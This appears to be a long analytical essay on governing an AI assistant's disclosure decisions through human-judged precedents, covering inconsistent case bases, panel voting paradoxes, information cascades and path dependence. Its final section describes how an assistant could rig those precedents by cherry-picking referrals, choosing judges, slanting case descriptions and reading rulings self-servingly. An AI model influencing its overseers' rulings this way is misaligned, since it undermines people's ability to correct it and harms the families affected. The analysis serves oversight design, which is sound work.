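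To find out why two judges ruled differently, someone could show them the full records of both cases and ask them to rule again. A judge who made a mistake will probably change her ruling. If the factors used to describe the cases left out a relevant fact, the judges will point to it. If they still disagree about the same facts, they probably have different values.

### Adding no new contradictions

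The assistant may have to act before anyone has sorted this out. In the notation of the reason model, with S1 for the request, S2 for competence, T1 for the health risk and T2 for the daughter's question, the two rulings are

$$c_1 = \langle \{S1, S2, T1\},\; \{S1\} \rightarrow \text{silent},\; \text{silent} \rangle$$

$$c_2 = \langle \{S1, T1, T2\},\; \{T1\} \rightarrow \text{tell},\; \text{tell} \rangle$$

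The first ranks {T1} below {S1}, and the second ranks {S1} below {T1}. A pair of reasons that a case base ranks in both directions is an inconsistency, and $\text{inc}(\Gamma)$ is the set of all inconsistencies in case base $\Gamma$. Here it contains only this pair.

The original reason model requires a consistent case base after every decision, so a single old contradiction would rule out every new ruling. Canavotto develops a suggestion of Horty's and requires only that the new decision add no inconsistency to those already present:

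$$\text{inc}\big(\Gamma \cup \{\langle X,\, R \rightarrow s,\, s\rangle\}\big) \subseteq \text{inc}(\Gamma)$$

If a competent man falls and asks for it to be kept secret, and his daughter phones, all four factors are present. The table shows what a judge may decide.

| Decision | Reason | Allowed? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell | {T1} | no | it would rank {S1, S2} below {T1}, which contradicts the first ruling |
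| Tell | {T1, T2} | yes | the daughter had not asked in the first case |
| Silent | {S1} | no | it would rank {T1, T2} below {S1}, which contradicts the second ruling |
| Silent | {S1, S2} | yes | competence was not among the facts of the second case |

The forbidden decisions are still forbidden despite the old contradiction between {S1} and {T1}, because each would create a contradiction between a new pair of reasons. The judge can rule either way, but a ruling to tell the daughter must rely on the fact that the daughter asked, and a ruling to stay silent must rely on the man's competence.

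In other cases, contradictory rulings still require one outcome. If another competent man falls and nobody asks, the judge must choose silence, just as she would have without the second ruling. She must choose telling if the facts of the second case recur exactly. When the only factors are the request and the health risk, the rulings conflict and she may choose either. The first ruling alone would have required the assistant to stay silent there, even about a man who might be confused, so the disagreement is useful here because people get to decide a doubtful case.

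Canavotto's example concerns people who want to change the country where they pay income tax. Mr. A had a permanent job abroad but lost because he had spent only a month there. Mrs. B had also spent only a month abroad, but she had opened a bank account there, and she won because of her job. Mr. C has a job abroad, has spent a month there and still owns a house at home. He must lose, since his case is weaker than Mrs. B's and his home country's case is stronger than it was against Mr. A. *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents* (Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh, 2025) shows how a program could explain this result by adding the facts one at a time. With only the short stay and the job, the precedents support both outcomes, but once the house is added, they support only a ruling against Mr. C.

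Canavotto's proof that a judge always has at least one permitted decision applies even when the case base is contradictory. The strongest possible ruling for each side cites every factor on that side. If precedent forbids even the strongest ruling for telling, an earlier judge must have chosen silence in a case that had all the present factors for telling, and for a reason that is also present now. The strongest ruling for silence would then only repeat rankings that follow from that precedent, so it can't add a contradiction.

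This keeps the assistant working, but it protects a mistaken ruling as firmly as a sound one, so designers should still try to remove contradictions. That may be easy in this example, because the second judge was free to rule "tell" and her only mistake was citing the health risk alone. If she says that the daughter's question mattered too, her reason becomes {T1, T2} and the two rulings no longer conflict.

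### Rank, date and jurisdiction

Courts have a simpler way to choose between conflicting precedents, which is to ask who decided them and when. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, turn this into a procedure, using the civil courts of England and Wales as their model. A court starts with the earlier cases that are relevant to the new one and then narrows them down:

- It keeps only rulings by courts whose decisions bind it. A county court's ruling binds nobody, for example.
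- It drops any ruling that a court with the necessary power has overruled.
- It drops its own past rulings that were *per incuriam*, which means that the court decided them in ignorance of a binding precedent. It must still follow a higher court's ruling, even one with this fault.
- From what is left, it follows the highest court, and among that court's rulings, the latest.

Suppose a man falls and asks the assistant to keep it secret, nobody knows whether he is competent, and his daughter has not phoned. Both earlier rulings apply to him, but they require opposite results. If the first came from an appeal panel and the second from a single judge, the assistant stays silent, even though the second is more recent. If both came from panels of equal rank whose rulings bind the assistant, it follows the later one and tells his daughter.

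Di Florio and colleagues prove that the procedure gives exactly one answer if at least one binding precedent remains and no two of the highest court's remaining rulings are simultaneous. They count rulings from the same day, or even the same week, as simultaneous if the later court had no chance to read the earlier decision. Simultaneous rulings would occur constantly in an AI system where hundreds of panels work in parallel. Designers could reduce their number by having one small panel settle conflicts and publish its rulings in order.

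These exceptions can also affect one another. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio et al., 2025) considers a court that overrules a precedent while ignoring another ruling that binds it. This makes the court's decision *per incuriam*, so the decision loses its power to overrule and the old precedent comes back into force. A program that only marked rulings as "overruled" would miss this, so a case base should record which decision overruled which, and on what authority.

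Following the higher-ranking or more recent ruling works well for correcting mistakes, because a higher panel can withdraw a bad ruling and everyone will know which one to follow. It works badly when rulings conflict because the cases were poorly described. If the latest ruling was about syringes, applying it to a case about a strong smell of marijuana would extend the confusion to another case.

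Conflicting rulings can also make the assistant erratic when judges have different values. Suppose 60% of judges favor silence in some type of case and 40% favor telling. If judges don't have to follow each other's rulings and the assistant always follows the latest one, two successive rulings by randomly chosen judges would differ 48% of the time ($2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4$). The assistant would then change its behavior after almost half of all rulings, even though no judge had changed their mind.

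### How a panel can contradict itself

Putting several judges on a panel reduces the influence of any one of them, but the panel can be inconsistent even if each member is consistent. Suppose three judges accept that the assistant should tell the daughter only if the risk is serious and the man is not competent.

| | Is the risk serious? | Is he not competent? | Tell her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
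| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Most judges accept each condition for telling her, but most also reject telling her. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts with several judges, and legal theorists call it the doctrinal paradox.

Another voting rule would not remove it. List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that no method of combining judgments can meet all of these conditions:

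- It works for any combination of individually consistent judgments.
- It gives every judge equal weight.
- It treats every question in the same way, so the panel's answer to each depends only on the votes on that question.
- The panel's answers are complete and consistent.

The three judges above show why. Because the method treats all judges alike and all questions alike, whether the panel accepts a statement can depend only on how many judges accept it. If two votes out of three are enough, the panel accepts "the risk is serious," "he is not competent" and "it is false that both are true," which have two votes each but cannot all be true. If two votes are not enough, the panel rejects "the risk is serious" and so has to accept the opposite statement, which has one vote. One vote must then be enough, so the panel also has to accept "both are true," which Judge A accepts, even though it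 has rejected "the risk is serious."

Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, calls this theorem the first of a long list. In practice, a panel has to give up one of the theorem's conditions. It can vote on the two conditions for telling the daughter and let the outcome follow, in which case the assistant tells her. Or it can vote only on the outcome, in which case the assistant stays silent.

Voting on the conditions protects confused people better than voting on the outcome, but it violates competent people's privacy slightly more often. Suppose each judge is right about each condition 80% of the time, independently. If the man is confused and in serious danger, a panel that votes on the conditions will correctly tell his daughter about 80% of the time, compared with 70% for a panel that votes on the outcome. If the danger is serious but he is competent, the panel that votes on the conditions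 will wrongly tell her 9% of the time, compared with 7% for the other panel. However, voting on the conditions makes sense only if the judges agree that those are the right conditions.

The paradox is worse for a system of precedent than for a single decision. If a clerk recorded the majority's view on each question, the case base would contain a ruling that the assistant should stay silent about a confused man in serious danger. The assistant could then apply that ruling to other confused men in serious danger, although all three judges would have told those men's families. The record should instead show each judge's answers separately. The panel could also review the combined answers before it finishes and decide which to change.

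### What averaging removes

Machine-learning teams face the same disagreements when several people label the same example, and they have often settled them by taking the majority label or the average. If six of ten people say the assistant should stay silent, the majority label is the same as if all ten had said so. On a scale from 1 to 5, five ratings of 1 and five of 5 average to 3, the same as if all ten people had given a 3. From the combined label alone, nobody can tell whether a disagreement came from a mistake, a vague description or a conflict of values, and a model trained on such labels can't learn which cases divide people.

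Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, was an early attempt to preserve disagreement among annotators. Their model predicts how each annotator would label a comment. A developer chooses the make-up of a jury, such as how many members should be women, and the system combines the predicted votes of annotators who fit. When practitioners chose juries for moderating online comments, 14% of the decisions changed. The developer has to state whose views count, which majority labels don't show. But the jurors' votes are predictions, so when a jury is divided, it is better to ask real people than to treat the result as a ruling.

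More capable models are not always better at predicting disagreement. In 2025, Jingwei Ni, Elliott Ash and colleagues tested whether language models could predict how people's labels would be divided. Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did worse, but asking ordinary chat models to reason step by step helped. Training on problems with a single right answer may teach a model to look for one even where people reasonably differ.

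### Learning which precedents to trust

The reason model can also use conflicting rulings without discarding any of them. When precedent allows either outcome but every decision would contradict some earlier ruling, Canavotto suggests comparing how many precedents conflict with each decision and how many support it. Morello and Ciabattoni show that, in the result model, choosing the outcome with the fewest conflicts amounts to a majority vote among the precedents that apply.

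A simple vote counts a poor precedent as much as a good one. Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray, in *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, therefore have a program learn how much to trust each precedent. For every past case to which a precedent applies, it checks whether the court reached the result the precedent required. If this happened $r$ times and failed to happen $s$ times, the estimated reliability is

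$$\mu = \frac{r}{r+s}$$

The program also tracks how uncertain this estimate is, since 9 out of 10 is stronger evidence than 1 out of 1. It then drops redundant precedents and combines the rest into a decision and a level of confidence, giving more weight to the reliable ones.

The researchers tested the method on 201 of the drug cases. In each of 30 random splits, they trained it on 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest. The score in the table averages performance on the two outcomes, and 1 would be perfect.

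| Method | Cases decided | Score on decided cases | Score with a default for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide only if all applicable precedents agree | 69% | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Majority vote of precedents | 83% | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Weight precedents by reliability | 86% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Random forest, a standard learned classifier | 100% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Weighting by reliability barely improved on a simple majority overall, but it can help in individual cases. In one case, two precedents favored the government, and a third, with exactly the same factors as the new case, favored the driver. The weighted method correctly ruled for the driver, against the majority. The weighted method also cited only about 2.5 precedents per decision, which makes its answers easier for a person to check.

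The first row may be the most useful for an assistant that can ask people. The last column assigns the most common outcome to undecided cases, but the assistant could send them to human judges instead. The differences in coverage suggest that about 17% of the test cases had conflicting precedents and another 14% had none that applied. Referring both groups would be a lot of work, but the assistant would decide the remaining cases more accurately than any other method in the table decides the cases it covers.

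Reliability here means agreement with other courts. If most judges put privacy first, the program will learn to treat a precedent from a judge who puts safety first as unreliable, just as if she had made a mistake. This may be acceptable when every court applies the same legal standard, as in the drug cases. But Morello and Ciabattoni also imagine a robot that treats its users' answers to questionnaires as precedents, and in that case the method could discard a minority's values without anyone noticing.

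### One shared case base or several

Designers could avoid some conflicts by letting each community keep its own case base, much as a court ruling in one jurisdiction usually doesn't bind courts in another. In a 2025 study of 15,000 people in five countries, Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. A single assistant trained on pooled rulings might give everyone the same compromise, which few would have chosen.

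Chen and Zhang's results on toxic posts are encouraging, because precedents from a group's own members helped predict that group's ratings. But they didn't test each group with the other group's precedents, so we don't know how much separating the precedents by group contributed. Designers could run this test before they divide a case base. If another community's precedents predict a community's new rulings about as well as its own precedents do, separating them would gain little.

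Keeping each community's rulings separate also has serious drawbacks. If ten communities share 1,000 rulings equally, each has only 100, and many more cases will have no precedent. Mistakes also take longer to correct. Every community needs the ruling that a knock on the head is dangerous for someone on blood thinners, because it depends on a medical fact.

It can also be hard to say which community a case belongs to. The elderly man may live in a place where judges favor privacy, while his daughter lives where they favor telling the family. Given the choice, each would pick the case base from their own community. Even within one community, a confused man may need protection from the views of his neighbors. Letting local majorities decide everything would only move the conflict to a smaller group.

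The best arrangement is probably a shared case base with limited local exceptions. Rulings that correct facts or descriptions would apply everywhere, as would a few protections, such as getting help for someone in immediate danger. Communities could rule differently on questions where judges still disagree after seeing the same full record, such as whether to tell a daughter about bruises that her competent father wants kept secret. The rules for deciding which community's rulings apply would have to be public and fixed before a dispute began. For a secret about the man's own body, the sensible choice is the community where he lives.

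## How early rulings shape later ones

Two communities whose judges hold the same views could face the same cases and still reach different rulings because the cases arrived in a different order. This is an example of path dependence, in which a system's outcome depends on the steps that led to it.

### The same two cases in a different order

Suppose a community gets two cases. In one, a competent man falls and asks the assistant to keep it secret. In the other, another competent man falls and asks the same, but his daughter phones and asks whether he has fallen. The judge in the first man's case thinks a request for secrecy outweighs a health risk, while the judge in the second thinks the health risk matters more. Both judges follow precedent as the reason model requires.

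| Which case comes first | First ruling | Second ruling | Next time a competent man falls and nobody asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fall without a call | silent, because he asked | tell, because of the health risk and her question | silent |
| The fall with a call | tell, because of the health risk | tell, because precedent requires it | tell |

If the case of the fall without a call is decided first, the second judge can't cite the health risk alone, so she also cites the daughter's question. If her case is decided first, she has no precedent to distinguish and writes only "tell, because his health is at risk." The other judge then gets a case with the same request, competence and risk. Nothing new in it favors silence, so he has to rule "tell" against his own view.

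Both communities applied precedent correctly. Their laws differ because the judge in the second row gave a broad reason. If she had also mentioned the daughter's question, her colleague could still have chosen silence, and both communities would have had the same law.

In *Path Dependence in the Law*, Hathaway finds three forms of path dependence in the common law. In the first, "increasing returns," each decision makes the next one more likely to go the same way. In *The Virtue of Path Dependence in the Law*, Sourgens (2016) gives the example of Microsoft Windows, which even a better operating system would struggle to displace because so many people already use it. Similarly, after five rulings for silence, a judge who wants to rule the same way can copy their reasons, while a judge who disagrees has to explain why the new case differs from all five.

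In the "evolutionary" form, sudden changes interrupt long stable periods but still build on what came before. If a man died after the assistant hid his fall, judges might quickly rewrite the rulings on secrecy but still think in terms of requests and competence. In "sequencing" path dependence, competing options come up one after another, so an early choice affects which options remain, as in the two communities.

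Some early rulings are harder to change than others. In *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, Bell (2013) argues that how much a rule can change depends on how many other parts of the law rest on it. The maintainers of a case base could measure this dependence by recording which later rulings cite each earlier one.

### When judges follow each other

Early rulings can mislead even judges who are free to disagree with them. One way this can happen is through an information cascade, in which people find it reasonable to follow earlier decisions whatever their own evidence suggests. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains the standard model.

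Suppose judges have to decide, one after another, whether people who take a certain sleeping pill are competent to ask for secrecy. Each judge has her own evidence, such as how clearly one man answered questions, and it points to the right answer 60% of the time. She also sees the earlier verdicts, but not the evidence behind them.

The first judge follows her evidence. If the second judge's evidence agrees with the first verdict, he rules the same way. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin. This gives three possibilities:

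| First two verdicts | Chance |
|---|---|
| Both right | $0.6 \times (0.6 + \tfrac12 \times 0.4) = 48\%$ |
| Both wrong | $0.4 \times (0.4 + \tfrac12 \times 0.6) = 28\%$ |
| One of each | $24\%$ |

After two matching verdicts, the third judge should follow them even if her own evidence points the other way, because the matching answer is still slightly more likely to be right (53%). Her verdict then tells the fourth judge nothing new, so he follows too, as does everyone after him. If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out and the process starts again with the third judge. The chance that the sequence settles on the wrong answer is therefore

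$$\frac{0.28}{0.48 + 0.28} \approx 37\%$$

A single judge would be wrong 40% of the time, and a long line of judges ruling one after another does hardly better. But if 101 judges pooled their evidence, most of it would point to the right answer about 98% of the time.

A slightly better judge at the start can make the result worse. If the first judge is right 61% of the time and everyone knows it, every later judge should follow her, so the sequence is right only 61% of the time instead of 63%. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority. Junior members of a panel could likewise rule first.

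In the model, everyone would accept the same answer if they had enough evidence. That is plausible for a question about a sleeping pill, but less so for one about whether privacy matters more than safety. A judge who puts safety first has little reason to follow colleagues who don't.

In *Stampede to Judgment*, Daughety and Reinganum (1999) apply the idea to American appeals courts. In their model, each court has some private information about how the Supreme Court would interpret the law and also sees what other appeals courts have decided. Later courts rely more on those decisions and less on their own information. The paper gives a real example in which six federal appeals courts upheld a basic provision of a law that the Supreme Court then found unconstitutional. If the last four courts were following the first two, the six rulings together were only slightly stronger evidence than the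 first two alone.

Mistakes of this kind can last, because higher courts rarely review decisions on which lower courts agree. An AI system that sends only conflicting rulings to a senior panel would have the same weakness. A system that followed a long series of similar rulings, as courts do under *jurisprudence constante*, would also have it, unless the system counted only rulings that judges had reached independently.

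Published reasons weaken a cascade because they reveal the evidence behind each ruling. Suppose the first judge writes "competent, because he answered every question clearly," and the second writes "competent, because of the earlier ruling, although the man in my case seemed muddled." A third judge who saw only the verdicts would count two for competence, but if she reads the opinions, she sees one piece of evidence on each side, so her own evidence decides the matter.

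A judge who writes only "I follow the earlier rulings" adds no evidence about whether those rulings were right. Designers could ask each judge to record her own view before she sees what others decided, and store that view even if precedent then requires the opposite ruling.

### Whether case law corrects itself

Many lawyers and economists are more optimistic. In 1921 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that "the eccentricities of judges balance one another." In 1977 Paul Rubin and George Priest argued that inefficient rules are more likely to end up in court, which gives judges more chances to replace them. This process would work poorly when an AI assistant wrongly keeps secrets, because those mistakes rarely lead to complaints.

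Gennaioli and Shleifer (2006), in *The Evolution of Common Law*, show that case law can improve even if disputes over bad rules are no more likely to reach judges. Their model has three main assumptions:

- Judges are biased in different directions, but even a biased judge dislikes mistakes that favor either side.
- Changing a precedent costs a judge some effort.
- Judges change the law by distinguishing precedents, which brings a new and relevant fact into the rule.

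In the paper's example, an unleashed dog has bitten someone. The dog's aggressiveness, $a$, and the crowdedness of the place, $d$, each range from 0 to 1, and every combination is equally likely. The owner should be liable if $a + d \ge 1$, but the first case raises only the question of aggressiveness. The judge rules that owners are liable if $a$ is at least some threshold $A$. With $A = 1/2$, the rule gives the wrong answer in 25% of situations, such as when a gentle dog runs loose on a playground.

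A later judge can distinguish this ruling by adding location. Owners of gentle dogs might be liable only where $d$ is above 3/4, and owners of aggressive dogs only where it is above 1/4. Mistakes then fall to 12.5% of cases. But a judge who strongly favored owners would excuse all owners of gentle dogs, and owners of aggressive dogs wherever $d$ was below 1/2. That rule is wrong in 25% of cases, and every mistake favors the owner.

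Gennaioli and Shleifer then average over all the sequences of judges who might hear the cases. If changing a precedent costs nothing, the expected social loss from mistakes changes as follows:

$$\text{loss after} = \mathbb{E}\big[A^2 + (1-A)^2\big] \times \text{loss before}$$

The factor in front is never more than 1, and it is 1/2 when every first judge chooses the middle threshold. Distinguishing therefore improves the law on average, however biased the judges are, if it takes little enough effort. The paper calls this result the "Cardozo Theorem." Some disagreement among judges can even help, because judges who all think alike may not bother to add the missing fact.

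Under the theorem, some sequences of rulings can still make the law worse. The law reaches the best possible rule only if all the judges are unbiased, changes take little effort, and the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Otherwise the first threshold continues to distort the law, because later judges have to build on it.

The equation also requires the second judge to come from the same mix of judges as the first. If the later judges all share an added bias, it can outweigh the benefit of the new fact. Judges must also be able to add facts, which a fixed list of factors would prevent.

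Evidence from real courts is less encouraging. *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, by Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, examines 465 state appeals court decisions from 1970 to 2005 that involved the economic loss rule in construction disputes. The rule generally stops people from suing in tort for purely financial losses. The law did not settle on a stable rule, and it developed differently from state to state. Path dependence would produce this pattern, although the states may also have differed in other ways.

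Sourgens defends path dependence on other grounds, arguing that it leaves the law open to new facts and that slow legal development extends protection to marginalized people. This only works if those people can get their cases heard, which a confused man may be unable to do.

### How AI strengthens early rulings

An assistant can apply one ruling thousands of times before a second judge sees a similar case. These decisions all copy one person's judgment, and counting them as support would automatically create a cascade. The case base should therefore record how many people independently decided a question and, separately, how often the assistant applied the answer.

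In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, which shows how far a single change can spread. This was a change in training, not a ruling, but a bad ruling in a shared case base could spread just as quickly. Central control also makes mistakes easier to fix once somebody notices them. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days, far faster than courts usually correct a precedent.

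Asking another company's model for a second opinion may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

The assistant's behavior can also change what people think is right. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked people whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy. The first participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A model trained on their answers exaggerated this bias, answering "more sad" 65% of the time. When new participants worked with the model, their own initial answers shifted from about 50% "more sad" to 56%. Another model trained on those answers would have started from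 a larger bias than the first.

Judging faces is very different from deciding whether to keep a secret, but a similar effect appears in personal conflicts. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that people who discussed such conflicts with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. The experiments did not follow people for years, so we don't know how long these changes last.

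Even a slow shift could mislead designers. Suppose 55% of people favor silence about minor falls when the assistant arrives, and it always stays silent. If a tenth of those who disagree come to accept silence each year, support will reach 73% after five years, and new judges will seem to confirm the original ruling. Some of this change may be reasonable, because people may have seen that silence did little harm. To measure how much is habit, researchers could compare these people with others who have never used the assistant.

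Early rulings can also pass from one model to the next. If developers train a new assistant on the old one's conversations, it will learn from thousands of applications of a ruling without any indication that they all came from one judge. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the previous one's output, and found that rare material disappeared first. Keeping 10% of the original human data greatly reduced the damage. In a case base, the rare material would include exceptions, such as a fall by someone who takes blood thinners.

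Removing every conversation about an overruled decision from the training data might not remove the decision's influence. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and colleagues had a model that preferred owls write lists of numbers, then trained a second model on those lists. The lists never mentioned owls, but the second model named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. The effect occurred only when both models started from the same or a closely matched base model. A developer who wants to remove an old ruling's influence should therefore start from a model that never learned it and retrain on the original human rulings that are still valid.

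### Reopening early rulings

Any way of reopening a ruling makes the assistant less predictable. *The Path Dependence of the Law* describes a similar tradeoff in courts. Precedent restrains judges with unusual preferences and lets people foresee the consequences of their actions. But it also makes it harder for judges to adjust to new conditions, and perhaps even to notice them, because a judge who sees nothing new in a case has little need to justify following the old ruling. Hathaway suggests that courts consider relaxing *stare decisis* where path dependence is likely to be especially harmful. For an assistant, such areas would include rulings that it applies often and whose mistakes rarely lead to complaints.

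Overruling removes a bad precedent at once, but it is a poor routine method. In *Overruling and the Instability of Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007), judges who overrule replace one rule with another they prefer, so the law becomes unstable and rarely reaches an efficient rule. Unlike distinguishing, overruling does not add a new fact for the rule to consider. Designers could reserve it for rulings that rest on a clear mistake.

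**Expiry dates** make judges reconsider rulings that nobody has challenged. In the cascade model, the mere possibility that the right answer has changed can make the next judge use her own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which the right answer has a 5% chance of changing after 100 decisions. The common verdict then changes a little over 9% of the time, nearly twice as often as the right answer does. An expiry date achieves little if judges can see the old verdict and simply renew it.

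**Blind re-decision** avoids that problem by giving new judges the original record without the verdict, the reasons or any later rulings. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe models in which a few people can't see earlier decisions and so rely on their own evidence. This can let everyone else eventually learn the right answer, even if such people become steadily rarer.

Suppose cascades have produced 100 rulings, 37 of them wrong, and 25 new judges re-decide each one blind. Each judge is independently right 60% of the time. The result depends on how many votes it takes to change a ruling.

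| Votes needed to change a ruling | Rulings changed | Wrong rulings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No re-decision | 0 | 37 |
| 13 of 25 | 41 | 15 |
| 16 of 25 | 16 | 22 |

A simple majority leaves the fewest mistakes, but it changes 41 rulings, about ten of which were already right. Requiring 16 votes corrects fewer mistakes but almost never replaces a right ruling with a wrong one. At ten minutes per vote, re-deciding one ruling takes about four hours of judges' time, which is not much for a ruling that affects thousands of households.

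These figures depend on the judges being independent. If they have all lived with an assistant that keeps secrets, hiding the old verdict won't remove its influence. Some of the judges should come from households without an assistant. Designers could also collect verdicts on test cases before launch, to measure later how far opinion has moved.

**Provisional rulings** limit the damage from mistaken rulings. The assistant could apply a new ruling only to very similar cases until a second judge, who hasn't seen it, reaches the same result. Zywicki (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law*, counts "weak precedent" among the conditions that once encouraged efficient rules. But the first judge may take less care if she knows her ruling is provisional. The economists Chen and Eraslan find that binding precedent can perpetuate mistakes and still leave people better off, because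 it leads judges to investigate early cases more thoroughly. A provisional ruling should still bind the assistant in the cases it covers, so that the first judge has a reason to get it right.

Whichever method designers choose, they can protect people who relied on the old ruling by applying the new one only to what people say after hearing about the change. If a man told the assistant about a minor fall because it had promised to keep such things secret, it should normally keep that secret even if judges later decide that it should tell families about new falls.

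## How an AI could influence the precedents that bind it

An assistant that refers cases to human judges also has to follow their rulings, which makes it a kind of party to every dispute it refers. A family in one of those disputes will usually appear only once. Courts often have the same imbalance between repeat and one-time parties, and legal scholars have studied how it affects the law.

### Repeat players

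*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) distinguishes "repeat players" from "one-shotters." An insurance company is a repeat player because it defends many similar claims, can afford to lose any one of them, and has the resources to pursue its long-term interests. An injured driver usually has only one claim and a lot at stake in it.

A case gives each side an immediate result, such as damages, and may also set a rule for later cases. The driver has little reason to care about the rule, but the insurer has good reason to, so it can settle claims that would probably lead to a bad rule and fight those likely to lead to a good one. As Lederman (2000) points out in *Precedent Lost*, a case that settles can't set a precedent. Galanter therefore expected precedents to favor repeat players. This could happen even if judges decided every case fairly.

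Galanter called his argument speculative, and his evidence is mixed. The office that handles the US government's Supreme Court cases approved appeals in only a tenth of the defeats it could have appealed, while the government's opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. But the government won about 70% of its appeals, only slightly more than the two-thirds that appellants won in general. He also noted that few lawsuits involve any disagreement about the rules, and that a company's staff may protect their own careers instead of the company's long-term interests.

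Later scholars disagreed about how much repeat playing matters. *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process* examines court opinions on the American Family and Medical Leave Act. People who win benefits without a judgment often leave no trace in the case law, so the opinions give a distorted picture of how disputes end. *A Classic at 25* (1999) objects that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing matters in litigation. *The Two Motifs of Why the Haves Come Out Ahead* replies that a large body of research confirms repeat players' relative success. But much of that research compares organizations with individuals, so it may partly measure the effect of money.

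An AI assistant would take part in far more cases than any insurer. It would have a stake in the rulings only if its training or goals made some better for it than others. Suppose developers train the assistant on users' ratings, and elderly people rate it higher when it keeps their secrets. Rulings in favor of keeping secrets would then lead to higher ratings, and the assistant could influence those rulings at four points.

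### Choosing the case and the judge

Suppose the assistant meets 1,000 disputes about whether to keep a secret from a family, and judges would rule for silence in half of them. It predicts their rulings correctly 80% of the time and refers only the disputes in which it expects them to rule for silence. It will refer 400 of the 500 disputes where they would rule for silence and 100 of the other 500. Rulings for silence will then make up 80% of the case base, although a fair sample would give 50%. Each ruling may be correct, but the assistant will decide the remaining 500 disputes itself, and in 400 of them the judges would have ruled for telling the family.

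The assistant could also influence rulings by choosing the judge. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their objective from people while already pursuing it. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and follows that parent's advice. Banking offers a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor," the child can determine the career by deciding which parent to ask.

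The paper calls such a process "riggable." In an unriggable process, the agent's policy, $\pi$, can't change the reward function, $R$, that it should expect to learn:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \pi] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \pi'] \quad \text{for all policies } \pi \text{ and } \pi'$$

Assigning judges at random would stop the assistant from picking a sympathetic one. But an agent can manipulate even an unriggable process. For example, a coin toss decides which side an agent will play at chess, and the agent earns a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it earns the reward by losing, which is much easier. White and Black are still equally likely to be the side whose win earns the reward, so the process still counts as unriggable.

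An auditor who checked only the overall share of rulings for silence could miss a similar reversal, because that share might look normal even if the assistant had obtained rulings for silence about dangerous falls and disclosure of trivial ones. Armstrong and colleagues therefore prefer "uninfluenceable" processes, in which the objective depends only on facts the agent can discover but not change.

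### Describing the facts

If the assistant writes the case description, it can influence both the verdict and how broadly that verdict applies as a precedent. A judge who reads only that the man "had a minor fall" may rule that the assistant should stay silent, without knowing that he hit his head.

The assistant could slant a description without any goal of its own, through sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) measures several forms of sycophancy with a test based on conflicts from r/AmItheAsshole. These include accepting the user's description of a situation without challenge and telling both people in the same conflict that they are not at fault. An assistant with these habits might describe the fall in the father's terms when he raises the matter and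 in the daughter's terms when she does, so the ruling could depend on who spoke first.

### Timing the referrals

The order in which cases are decided can change the law even when nobody chooses that order. An assistant that chose the order could refer the most sympathetic request for secrecy first and hold back a harder one until the judges had written a broad reason for their ruling. This would take more planning than any of the other methods, because the assistant would need to remember what the case base contained and anticipate how each ruling would affect the next. It also couldn't delay urgent cases, such as the daughter's phone call.

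### Reading past rulings

Even the short ruling on the fall had 72 possible readings. An assistant could therefore broadly interpret rulings that favor staying silent, narrowly interpret those that favor telling, and still cite a real precedent for every decision.

An AI can influence precedents by how it interprets them, even if it has no interest in future cases, because a convenient interpretation helps it in the present one. This influence is also the hardest to notice, since no human judge takes part. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) found that when written principles conflicted with what training had rewarded, models increasingly came up with reasons not to follow the principles.

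### Whether the assistant needs a plan

A skeptic could reply that an AI without goals across cases has no reason to shape precedent. An insurer spends money to get a favorable rule because it expects to use that rule in later cases. An AI whose only objective is to handle the present conversation well would gain nothing from such a rule.

This is a good argument against assuming that every assistant acts strategically, but an assistant can behave the same way without a strategy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) notes that "sycophancy" traditionally meant calculated insincerity for personal gain, which assumes a human motive. A model may be sycophantic simply because training rewarded it.

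| Point of influence | What a deliberate strategy would require | What could produce the same habit |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases and judges | a goal that lasts across cases, and good predictions of rulings | training that penalizes the assistant when a judge rejects its suggested answer |
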